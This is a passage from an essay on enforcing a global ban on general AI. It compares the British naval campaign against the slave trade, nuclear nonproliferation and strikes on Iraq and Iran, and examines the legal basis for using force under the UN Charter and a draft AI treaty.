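Britain therefore needed other countries' permission, which it obtained by signing treaties with them one at a time. Portugal and Spain signed in 1817, the Netherlands signed in 1818, and Brazil agreed in 1826 in return for British recognition of its independence. Each treaty let the two countries' warships search each other's merchant ships for slaves, and it set up courts with judges from both sides.

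*Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law* (Martinez, 2008) explains how these mixed courts worked. If the British judge and the foreign judge disagreed, they drew lots to choose one of two arbitrators, one from each country, who cast the deciding vote. This happened ten times in the British-Brazilian court at Freetown, and the arbitrator always sided with the judge from his own country, so the draw decided the case. In 81 of that court's 109 cases, no Brazilian judge took part. Many officials died of tropical diseases, and Britain replaced its own faster than its partners did.

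When a court condemned a ship, officials auctioned it and the two governments split the proceeds. The captors usually got prize money, and the captives received certificates of freedom. The courts could not punish the crew, and many sailors joined another slave ship.

The treaties also had serious gaps. At first, British warships could not legally seize a ship that had no captives on board yet, even if it was full of shackles. They also could not legally seize Portuguese ships south of the equator. When a British warship caught the Maria da Gloria with more than 400 captives, the court in Rio de Janeiro refused the case because the ship was Portuguese, so a British crew sailed it back across the Atlantic to Freetown. The court there released it because it had been captured south of the equator, and it set off for the Americas again with its captives. *International Criminal Law and Legal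 Memories of Abolition*, which studies this case and three others, concludes that the courts could free people only if the search and seizure had been lawful, and the captives had no rights of their own to rely on.

Slave traders adapted to each new rule. In 1835 Spain agreed to an "equipment clause", which let the courts condemn a ship for carrying things like chains, planks for a slave deck or far too much food and water for its crew. Traders then used the Spanish flag less and the Portuguese flag much more.

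### Force against Portugal and Brazil, but not the United States

Portugal refused to accept an equipment clause. In 1839 Parliament passed the Palmerston Act, which authorized the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent. British courts tried the captured ships. Portugal gave in and signed a full treaty in 1842.

When Brazil announced in 1845 that it would leave its treaty, the Aberdeen Act authorized the same treatment of Brazilian ships. These laws were hard to reconcile with the Le Louis judgment, though Martinez points out that Britain could now cite both countries' promises to end the trade.

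Britain also increased its West African patrol from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about thirty after 1844. Even so, traders were taking more than 78,000 captives a year from West Africa by the late 1840s, close to the record. Kaufmann and Pape mostly blame Britain's 1846 decision to drop the extra duties on foreign sugar, which raised the demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba.

In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbors and burned slave ships and depots on shore. In September Brazil passed a new law against the trade, and this time its government enforced it.

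Britain was much more careful with strong countries. France accepted mutual searches in 1831, but British seizures caused so much anger there that the two governments suspended the arrangement in 1845. The United States refused search rights for decades. In 1841 Britain claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag were really American, but backed down after fierce protests. In 1858 it began searching ships in Cuban waters, then withdrew when the American reaction raised fears that the United States might seize Cuba.

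The American navy also captured 103 slave ships between 1837 and 1862, but courts convicted few traders and only one was executed. For many years American law did not cover ships that had not yet loaded captives, so traders could sail to Africa under the American flag and switch to another one there. The United States finally accepted mutual searches and mixed courts in 1862, during the Civil War, when the slave states had left the Union.

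### Results and costs

| Measure | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the mixed courts | More than 600, about nine in ten ending in condemnation | Martinez |
| People freed by the mixed courts | Nearly 80,000 | Martinez |
| Share of slave ships caught, including by British courts | A fifth to a quarter | Historians cited by Martinez |
| People shipped across the Atlantic, 1811–1850 | About 2.1 million | Kaufmann and Pape |
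| British deaths, mostly from disease | About 5,000 | Kaufmann and Pape |
| Direct cost of suppression, 1808–1867 | 0.05% of national income a year | Kaufmann and Pape |
| Total cost, including lost trade | 1.78% of national income a year | Kaufmann and Pape |

Traders shipped about 26 others for each person the mixed courts freed. The overall ratio was somewhat better, because British courts freed people too. The navy also seized at least 225 ships before they had loaded any captives. At the usual 400 people per ship, those seizures might have spared 90,000 people, but Martinez warns that traders may have put many of them on other ships.

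A catch rate of a fifth to a quarter is too low to deter most traders. By the deterrence formula, a trader who loses as much on a captured voyage as he earns on a successful one will keep sailing until the navy stops more than half of all voyages. The trade did become more expensive, as the price of slaves rose and some insurers stopped covering ships seized under the treaties, but demand was strong enough to keep the trade going.

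Some witnesses told Parliament that the patrols had made the voyage crueler by leading traders to pack captives more tightly. Charles Hotham, who had commanded the African squadron, did not believe that any method he knew could end the trade. In March 1850 the House of Commons nevertheless voted 232 to 154 against abandoning the treaties and patrols, three months before the raids on Brazil.

National interest does not easily explain why Britain kept up its patrols. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied votes on ending the patrols and found that moral conviction explained support for them better than anything else. Kaufmann and Pape argue that politicians also needed antislavery votes. Protestants outside the Church of England, the core of the movement, made up about 21% of voters after 1832, and the two main parties were usually only 4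 to 16 percentage points apart, so neither could risk losing them. A ban on general AI might need a similar group of voters who care enough to sustain it for decades under governments of different parties.

These costs also bear on the earlier question of whether a leading state would give up general AI. Britain's cost of enforcement, *C* in that calculation, was 0.05% of national income, and the value of what it gave up, *F*, was more than thirty times as large. (The losses Kaufmann and Pape list add up to 1.95%, not 1.78%, which makes the gap slightly wider.) Part of *F* came from freeing the slaves in Britain's own colonies, which went beyond stopping the trade. Still, policing other countries cost Britain much less than giving up the business, and the same could easily be true of AI.

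### How much of this was the navy's doing

Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade and independent French and American decisions with ending the rest. They include the Brazilian and Cuban bans in the 80%, on the grounds that both countries acted under British pressure.

Martinez gives more weight to what happened on shore. The oceans were too large to police, and the trade was most vulnerable where captives were sold in the Americas. For decades officials in Cuba and Brazil let slave ships land and ignored open auctions. In 1836 a Havana newspaper advertised newly imported Africans for sale, more than fifteen years after Spain outlawed the trade. The trade to Cuba and Brazil ended soon after each government began to enforce its own law.

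These accounts are compatible for Brazil, where the new law came three months after the British raids. Martinez allows that other things probably helped to change attitudes, so it is hard to know whether force alone would have worked. Cuba is weaker evidence of British power. The trade to Cuba grew again in the 1850s, largely on ships with American flags or none, and Britain could do little about it while the United States objected. Martinez thinks the turning point was Britain's 1862 treaty with the United States, because it removed the last flag that protected slave ships and convinced Cuban officials that the trade was finished. The Civil War, rather than the Royal Navy, had changed American policy. Cuba banned slave imports in 1867.

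### Commerce and empire

French and American critics suspected at the time that Britain wanted control of the seas. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery because its sugar colonies were declining and industrial capitalists no longer needed them. Kaufmann and Pape consider this argument discredited. The colonies were thriving when Britain abolished the trade, and Britain's share of world sugar production then fell from 55% to 15% by 1850. They also find little sign that suppression increased British trade with Africa.

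The charge is stronger against individuals. Helfman reports that a circle of merchants in Freetown apparently conspired to keep auction bids low so they could buy confiscated goods cheaply and resell them. One governor, William Maxwell, sent armed expeditions against trading posts, one of them more than 200 miles away, which brought back ships, ivory and cotton as well as captives. The 1807 act also let officials bind freed people as apprentices for up to 14 years. Thorpe himself protested that Britain was creating a new slavery in a colony founded for freedom. In Cuba and Brazil, people the mixed courts had freed often ended up in conditions close to slavery.

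The campaign also prepared the way for colonial rule, even if nobody planned this in 1807. Treaties with African chiefs gave Britain and France the right to enforce the ban on the chiefs' land. Kaufmann and Pape say that the naval stations had almost no use at first beyond suppressing the trade, but that they may have become useful in the 1880s, when European powers divided up Africa. According to *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), the fight against the slave trade produced a new idea of military intervention for humanitarian ends, and abolition became a guiding principle of "civilisational" action. *Unanticipated consequences of "humanitarian intervention"* (2010) describes the campaign as largely successful but in need of corrections that had far-reaching effects. An enforcer of an AI ban could start with equally sincere motives and still acquire bases, inspection rights and habits of command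 that later governments would use for other purposes.

### What carries over to AI

Britain's experience supports the view that a lead in one field is decisive against weak countries but much less so against strong ones. Portugal and Brazil gave in to force, while France and the United States could refuse. The United States and China could similarly refuse an enforcer of an AI ban.

Forbidden AI projects would probably also move to wherever the rules were weakest, as slave traders moved from flag to flag. The equipment clause is the best precedent for dealing with evasion because it let the courts act against preparations for slave trading. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would similarly restrict large clusters of chips before anyone trains a forbidden model on them. Local cooperation would matter at least as much as it did in Brazil, because data centers are on land that some government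 controls.

But illegal AI clusters would be harder to spot than slave ships were. Slave ships carried shackles and hundreds of people, and judges sometimes even relied on the smell as evidence, whereas a cluster of 1,000 H100s looks much like any other small data center.

The navy could also miss most slave ships and still do good, because each ship it caught meant hundreds of people freed. A ban on superintelligence can't partly succeed in this way if one completed system is enough to end the ban. An enforcer that stopped only a fifth of determined projects would have less than a 1% chance of stopping three in a row.

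Britain could take sixty years to suppress the slave trade because its naval lead lasted that long, whereas Turchin thought a decisive lead in narrow AI might last no more than a year. The Royal Navy also didn't need to trade in slaves to catch slave traders, but an AI enforcer's best tools may be the systems it is trying to ban.

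## How nuclear powers have enforced limits on nuclear weapons

Unlike Britain's long naval lead, the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only from 1945 to 1949, and the United States never used it to impose a ban. A treaty later limited who may have nuclear weapons, and several governments have since bombed countries they suspected of breaking those limits.

### The American offer of 1946

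In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the US government's wartime research, estimated that the American and British lead in nuclear weapons would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They thought that only international agreements against secret research and surprise attacks could provide security. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium ore. The Soviet Union got ore from eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia and tested its first bomb in August 1949. Weeks earlier, the CIA had judged 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

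In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United States' plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world and license and inspect the less dangerous ones. It would also be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives.

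International ownership was supposed to make cheating easy to recognize. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, any other such plant would be a breach, whatever its purpose. Baruch also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic research, because otherwise it could not detect misuse or judge which work was dangerous. An AI enforcer that kept to narrow tools would instead have to recognize forbidden work without doing any of it.

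Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working. Baruch also demanded that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate" the agreement, although the UN Charter let any of the five great powers block punishment. He wanted punishment to be fast because he estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

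Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Baruch's order would have opened Soviet mines and factories to foreign managers while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not making any. An AI leader that asked its rivals to accept inspections now and promised to give up its own general systems later would probably face the Soviet objection.

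Gromyko also said that removing the veto violated the Charter. The veto mattered a great deal to the Soviet Union because the United States could usually count on a majority of the votes. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted the plan on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the plan then had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto, and the talks stalled.

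The Soviet Union might have rejected the Baruch Plan even on better terms. University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb.

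### Why the United States did not attack

Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. Groves wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy the plants of any country that tried. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control.

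American leaders rejected preventive war for practical reasons as well as moral ones. The country had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later. These were too few to defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could have responded by overrunning Western Europe. American intelligence also knew too little about the Soviet project to strike only its plants. Calls for preventive war continued after the Soviet test. In September 1950 Truman publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators, and the air force suspended a general who had advocated it.

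The United States knew it was ahead, but it could not find the forbidden project and did not want to fight the war needed to stop it. Modern surveillance might have found the plants, but it would not have made the United States more willing to fight.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is openly unequal. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. Any member may leave on three months' notice.

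Much of the enforcement happened outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany, Japan and South Korea, which gave them less reason to want their own bombs and meant they could lose that protection if they built them. In the 1970s it got South Korea to drop a secret weapons program by warning that the alliance was at risk. It pressed Taiwan to stop similar work in the 1970s and again in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA defected.

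Governments have started or considered more than 30 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect is hard to judge, since many of those governments had other reasons to stop, such as cost. Four countries besides the original five have nuclear weapons today. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined in 1991.

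The enforcers also overlooked some programs when they had other priorities. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its uranium enrichment, then restored it because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. In 1969 Richard Nixon apparently accepted Israel's nuclear weapons as long as Israel didn't announce them. An enforcer of a ban on general AI would also be tempted to overlook a program run by an ally it badly needed.

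### What bombing has done to nuclear programs

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011), the best-known study of attacks on nuclear facilities, examines whether 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. Peacetime raids caused only modest delays. Wartime attacks were less successful, because attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

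The peacetime finding rests on very few cases. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Both countries had put their main facilities in one place. Any estimate of how long a raid delayed a program also depends on a guess about how fast the program would have advanced without it.

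Fuhrmann and Kreps also looked at governments that seriously considered an attack and held back. They found that countries usually bombed another country's nuclear facilities only when the two had a history of violent conflict. That pattern is a poor basis for a ban that is supposed to treat all violators alike. Attackers have also targeted weaker countries. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when attackers targeted nuclear sites or materials in states without nuclear weapons. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear program, but the United States never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

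According to Kreps and Fuhrmann, the successful strikes came well before a threat was imminent, when international law is least likely to excuse them. Strikes to enforce an AI training limit would almost inevitably have this problem, because a low limit is meant to let the enforcer act long before anyone gets close to superintelligence.

### Iraq, 1981 to 2003

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. According to Fuhrmann and Kreps, France then refused to help Iraq's nuclear program further.

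Critics of the raid, including the political scientist Dan Reiter, argue that Osirak was poorly suited to making bomb material, especially with French technicians and IAEA inspectors watching it. They also think the raid made Saddam Hussein more determined to get nuclear weapons. Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret, with many more people and much more money. IAEA inspectors kept visiting the sites Iraq declared and missed the secret work. Some of the critics believe that by the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was nearly able to build a weapon.

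Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor could have delayed one route to a bomb and sped up another. Saddam had wanted a weapon before the raid, so critics can't show that it caused the secret program that followed, but that program was much harder to detect than a reactor. The owner of a bombed data center might likewise divide the remaining equipment among sites too small to spot by satellite.

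In 1991 American and allied bombers had limited success against Iraq's nuclear plants because, as Fuhrmann and Kreps explain, the attackers did not know which plants existed or where they were. Inspectors did much better after the war. Because Iraq had just lost, it accepted ceasefire terms that gave UN and IAEA teams the right to go anywhere in the country and continued sanctions until the teams were satisfied. Iraqi officials hid equipment, and soldiers once held a team in a Baghdad parking lot for four days after it found documents about the weapons program. The inspectors still uncovered the enrichment work, destroyed its plants and had Iraq's bomb-grade uranium shipped out of the country.

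The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing them, and Iraq kept them out for four years. During that time, American and British intelligence came to believe that Iraq had restarted its weapons programs. One piece of evidence was Iraq's purchase of aluminum tubes, which the CIA thought were centrifuge parts but were actually for rockets. The inspectors returned in November 2002 and had found no sign of a revived nuclear program when they had to leave in March 2003, days before the United States invaded. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the program in 1991.

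The United States had the best satellites and signals interception in the world and still mistook an innocent Iraqi purchase for a breach. It would probably have made fewer mistakes if inspectors had been in Iraq all along.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). If enriched further to weapons grade, about 90%, this stock would have been enough for roughly ten bombs. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons had ever made uranium enriched to 60%.

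Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from June 13 to 24, 2025, and the United States struck three of them on June 22. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. An early American intelligence report estimated that Iran's nuclear program had been delayed by only a few months, according to Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025). Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative* describes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's claim that the program had been set back by years.

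Later estimates fell in between. Sources told Reuters, in a story the Miami Herald carried, that before the strikes American agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and that afterward they thought it would take nine months to a year. The strikes therefore added about six months. The second war, which began in February 2026, left the estimate unchanged, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). American forces largely avoided nuclear targets in that war, and AI-assisted planning was of little use against uranium that nobody could locate.

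A 2015 agreement had achieved a similar margin without bombing. It limited Iran's enrichment so that producing enough material for one bomb would take about a year, and inspectors monitored the plants. Its main limits were due to expire by about 2031, so it was only a partial solution. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019.

Iran had already reduced inspectors' access in 2021, but they lost far more because of the strikes. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but the bombing started that day. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

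Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. It later let inspectors return to undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In early 2026 the IAEA saw in commercial satellite images that vehicles were regularly visiting the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It asked to look inside, and Iran refused. After the second war began, inspectors got into only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

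In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that observers saw the referral as largely symbolic, because China and Russia could veto any sanctions. Baruch had tried to prevent such vetoes eighty years earlier.

Iran says it is refusing inspections because of the threat of further attack. In November it told the IAEA that discussions could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). This could be an excuse, but the threat was real, since American aircraft had bombed Iranian defense systems that same month, Euronews reported. While the uranium is missing, outsiders cannot judge whether the strikes have sped up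 a covert effort, as critics say happened in Iraq.

| Use of force | Effect on the program | Effect on inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli raid on Iraq, 1981 | Destroyed one reactor; Iraq turned to secret enrichment | Kept visiting declared sites and missed the secret work |
| Gulf War, 1991 | Damaged known sites and missed others | Gained sweeping access and dismantled the program |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | No program to stop | Had to leave just before the invasion |
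| Strikes on Iran, 2025 | Added about six months to the time needed for a bomb | Lost access to the bombed sites and track of the uranium |
| War on Iran, 2026 | No change in the estimate | Reached only Bushehr |

### Enriched uranium and AI chips

Nuclear limits depend heavily on how hard it is to make bomb material. Baruch called control of raw materials the keystone of his plan, but uranium ore turned out to be fairly common. The lasting bottleneck has been the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. The most advanced AI chips have a similar bottleneck, because only a few companies can make them.

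The United States once pressed Taiwan and South Korea to give up their nuclear weapons programs. It could press the same two governments over AI chips, because TSMC is in Taiwan and two of the three main producers of high-bandwidth memory are in South Korea. It has no such influence over China's own chip industry.

Uranium is much easier to account for than AI chips. Before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA had verified 432.9 kg of Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, or 98%. Epoch AI could match only about 78% of the world's leading AI chips to a particular company, and it used estimates, not inspections. Uranium also leaves radioactive particles that inspectors can detect by wiping surfaces, even after the material is gone, while chips leave no similar trace.

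Civilian nuclear fuel needs further processing before it can be used in a bomb. The fuel at Bushehr, for example, is enriched to only 4.5%, so Iran would have to enrich it further. An AI chip that runs a medical model can also train a forbidden one with different software. Inspectors of AI chips would therefore need to monitor how people use them, whereas nuclear inspectors can do much of their work by measuring and counting material.

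A ban on general AI would be easier to enforce in one respect, because hidden chips break down or become outdated, and a violator could not easily replace them if chip factories were under control. Highly enriched uranium lasts for millions of years, so Iran's missing stock will remain dangerous until somebody finds it. But the enforcer benefits from this difference only if the ban lasts for many years and better algorithms don't make old chips more useful in the meantime.

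In all these cases, inspectors also needed permission from governments, which gave it because they wanted something in return or had lost a war. Scher and colleagues suggest rewarding countries that join a ban with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, much as the NPT offers reactors. Their bargain would be fairer than the NPT in one respect, because the United States and China would have to obey the same training limits as everyone else. But the great powers that enforced the NPT kept their own nuclear weapons, and they probably would not have worked so hard to enforce a treaty that took those weapons away.

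## Legal authority to enforce a ban by force

In the early 1800s, governments could go to war for almost any reason. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the United Nations, now forbids members to use force against other states. To bomb a data center abroad, an enforcer would need the host state's consent, a claim of self-defense, or authorization from the UN Security Council.

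Article 2(4) also forbids threats of force, and an enforcer would rely on threats much more often than on attacks. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, concluded that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. Governments often make such threats anyway, as American presidents did when they told Iran for years that all options were on the table.

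### What states can agree to

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty banning general AI would bind only the states that accepted it. India, Israel and Pakistan did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty by building nuclear weapons, because they never joined it. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice found that no rule limits a state's armaments except those the state has accepted. By the same reasoning, a state that has accepted no limits on AI is probably free to train a model of any size.

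States can also consent to foreign force on their own territory, as governments do when they invite in foreign troops. Consent given years in advance is less reliable, because a government hiding a forbidden project would try to withdraw its consent once the enforcer threatened to act.

Cyprus is a discouraging precedent. When it became independent in 1960, a treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey the right to take action to restore its constitutional order. Turkey relied on that right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek government. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention, but Turkish troops never left. Lawyers still dispute whether the treaty allowed force at all.

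An enforcer could not solve the problem by forcing other states to sign, because a treaty is void if one side obtained it by using or threatening force in breach of the UN Charter. The state Turchin imagines, which would take over the world and then ban advanced AI, could never get a valid treaty that way. Many developing countries wanted the Vienna Convention to treat economic pressure the same way, but the conference only adopted a separate declaration condemning it, so the sanctions that Scher and colleagues would use on reluctant countries would probably leave those countries' signatures valid.

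### Self-defense and the Caroline test

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read this literally, but others, and many governments, think a state may strike first if an attack is imminent.

Their usual test comes from an incident in 1837, when British forces crossed from Canada into New York State and burned the Caroline, a steamboat supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

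*Pre-emptive force* is used against an imminent attack, and *preventive force* against a danger that is still distant. Preventive force has little legal support. In 2002 the United States argued that terrorism and weapons of mass destruction called for a looser concept of imminence, but few governments accepted this. In 2004 a panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan concluded that states should take distant dangers to the Security Council.

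Forbidden AI training is hard to fit into this law. A training run is not an attack, and the people behind it may not want to hurt anyone. Supporters of a ban mostly fear that a system will escape its makers' control, which is more like a reactor accident than an invasion. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the ICJ considered whether Iran had aimed its earlier attacks specifically at the United States. An enforcer could not show that an accident was aimed at it.

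The enforcer's best argument is that a state that waited for a superintelligence to attack might have no way to defend itself. Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that judgments of imminence should consider how bad the harm would be and whether there would be another chance to prevent it. He was writing about terrorists, who do intend to attack, but the risk of waiting makes his reasoning suit superintelligence too.

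This argument would be strongest if the enforcer had solid evidence that a government was weeks away from superintelligence and planned to use it against others. It would be weak against a training run just above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, because dozens of existing models have passed that level without causing a catastrophe.

### How governments judged earlier strikes

Israel told the Security Council that it had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in self-defense. In Resolution 487 (1981), the Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. It also recognized Iraq's right to peaceful nuclear energy and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions.

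The UN Security Council resolution condemning Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. An enforcer that bombed a country whose data centers had passed inspection would be in a position similar to Israel's. Its legal case would be stronger if inspectors had found a breach and the government had refused to correct it.

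| Use of force | Legal argument | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Israel against Iraq, 1981 | Self-defense | Unanimous condemnation by the Security Council |
| United States and Britain against Iraq, 1998 | Earlier Security Council resolutions | Objections from Russia and China; no resolution |
| United States and allies against Iraq, 2003 | Earlier Security Council resolutions | Annan called the invasion illegal |
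| Israel against Syria, 2007 | None; Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018 | Almost no protest except from Syria |
| Israel and the United States against Iran, 2025 | Self-defense | Condemnation by Russia and China; no resolution |

The Security Council has not condemned a strike on a nuclear program since 1981. Some lawyers see this as a sign that the rule against the use of force is weakening, but the United States can veto any resolution against itself or Israel, so the lack of condemnation is poor evidence of what most governments think. The ICJ also reasoned in 1986 that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by claiming an exception to it. An enforcer could probably strike a weak country without being punished, but that would not give it a legal right to do so.

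### Article XII of the draft treaty

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Its website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose writers say they are "not well-versed in international law". Article XII of the draft, which covers the use of force, states that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party, cites the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and concludes that the scale and speed of the danger may require pre-emptive action.

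It then lets any party take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. The party needs credible evidence that someone is working toward superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or "imminently intends" to. The action must also be necessary, proportionate and a last resort.

"Imminently" is a much weaker requirement here than in the Caroline test. Webster required an imminent attack, but *Article XII* requires only that forbidden work is about to begin, perhaps years before anyone has a dangerous system. The website's draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so one training run just over the limit could justify a strike even if the resulting model was harmless. Although the article calls this force pre-emptive, most of what it allows is preventive.

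That may matter less between parties, who would have accepted the limits and the risk of attack when they signed. The treaty's drafters could argue that a violator's consent makes an attack on it lawful, so the attack does not need to be justified as self-defense. But the violator could reply that it had withdrawn its consent, and the Cyprus case suggests that other governments might take its side.

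Non-parties have not agreed to the treaty, but *Article XII* applies to them too. Article I of the website's draft denies them AI chips, supervised or not, and requires parties to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable measures against superintelligence projects on their territory. According to a note, a non-signatory's superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

Refusing to sell chips to countries outside the treaty would usually be lawful, but bombing them usually would not be. If no party already has the right to bomb these countries, the parties can't create that right by granting it to one another. The UN Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. A treaty that nearly every state had joined might help persuade the Security Council to act, or lead to a customary rule that bound non-members. But customary rules usually take time to form,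 and a state that had objected from the beginning could claim to be exempt.

The waiver of reprisals also binds only parties. They agree not to answer measured Protective Actions with reprisals or sanctions, and not to treat them as aggression or as a reason to use force. This could help keep a strike on one party from turning into a wider war. But a non-party that was struck could reasonably claim to be the victim of an armed attack and fight back in self-defense under Article 51.

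An attacked country's allies could also help defend it. China has had a mutual defense treaty with North Korea since 1961. If China joined the ban, North Korea stayed out and the United States bombed a North Korean data center, the ban would commit China to accepting a strike that the treaty commits it to help resist.

Scher and colleagues keep the self-defense claim, the reach over non-parties and the waiver almost word for word. They call the text an agreement instead of a treaty, and they write that parties "do not regard" Protective Actions as provocative, where the earlier text has "shall not regard". Since "shall" usually signals a binding duty, the newer wording is slightly less clear about the parties' obligations to one another.

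A larger change is in who governs the ban. The website's draft has a 15-member Executive Council that includes all five permanent members of the Security Council, while the newer version begins with only the United States and China. The smaller body would decide faster, but its decisions would carry less weight with the three other governments that can veto Security Council action.

Scher and colleagues list several precedents for Protective Actions, including Stuxnet, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran. These show that states use force this way, but not that the law allows it. The list omits the strike on the Osirak reactor, which the Security Council condemned. Scher and colleagues think a state will protect itself whatever an agreement says, and that spelling out when force is acceptable will improve deterrence and make abuse harder. These are reasonable grounds for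 including an article on Protective Actions, even if the article's legal claim is too broad.

### Authorization by the Security Council

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorize force once it finds a threat to international peace. The threat does not have to be deliberate, since the Council called the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat. The Council's decisions bind every UN member, so it could lawfully enforce a ban against countries that had never joined it.

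A Security Council resolution authorizing force needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. These five can block action against themselves and against countries they protect. The Council could therefore authorize an attack on a small state's project, but not on an American or Chinese one.

Resolution 1540 (2004) is probably the best model for a ban. The Council passed it unanimously after investigators exposed the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network for selling nuclear technology. It requires every state to outlaw attempts by private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials. Some governments complained that the Council's 15 members were making law for the whole world. The committee that oversees the resolution was still reporting to the Council in March 2026, according to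 Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026).

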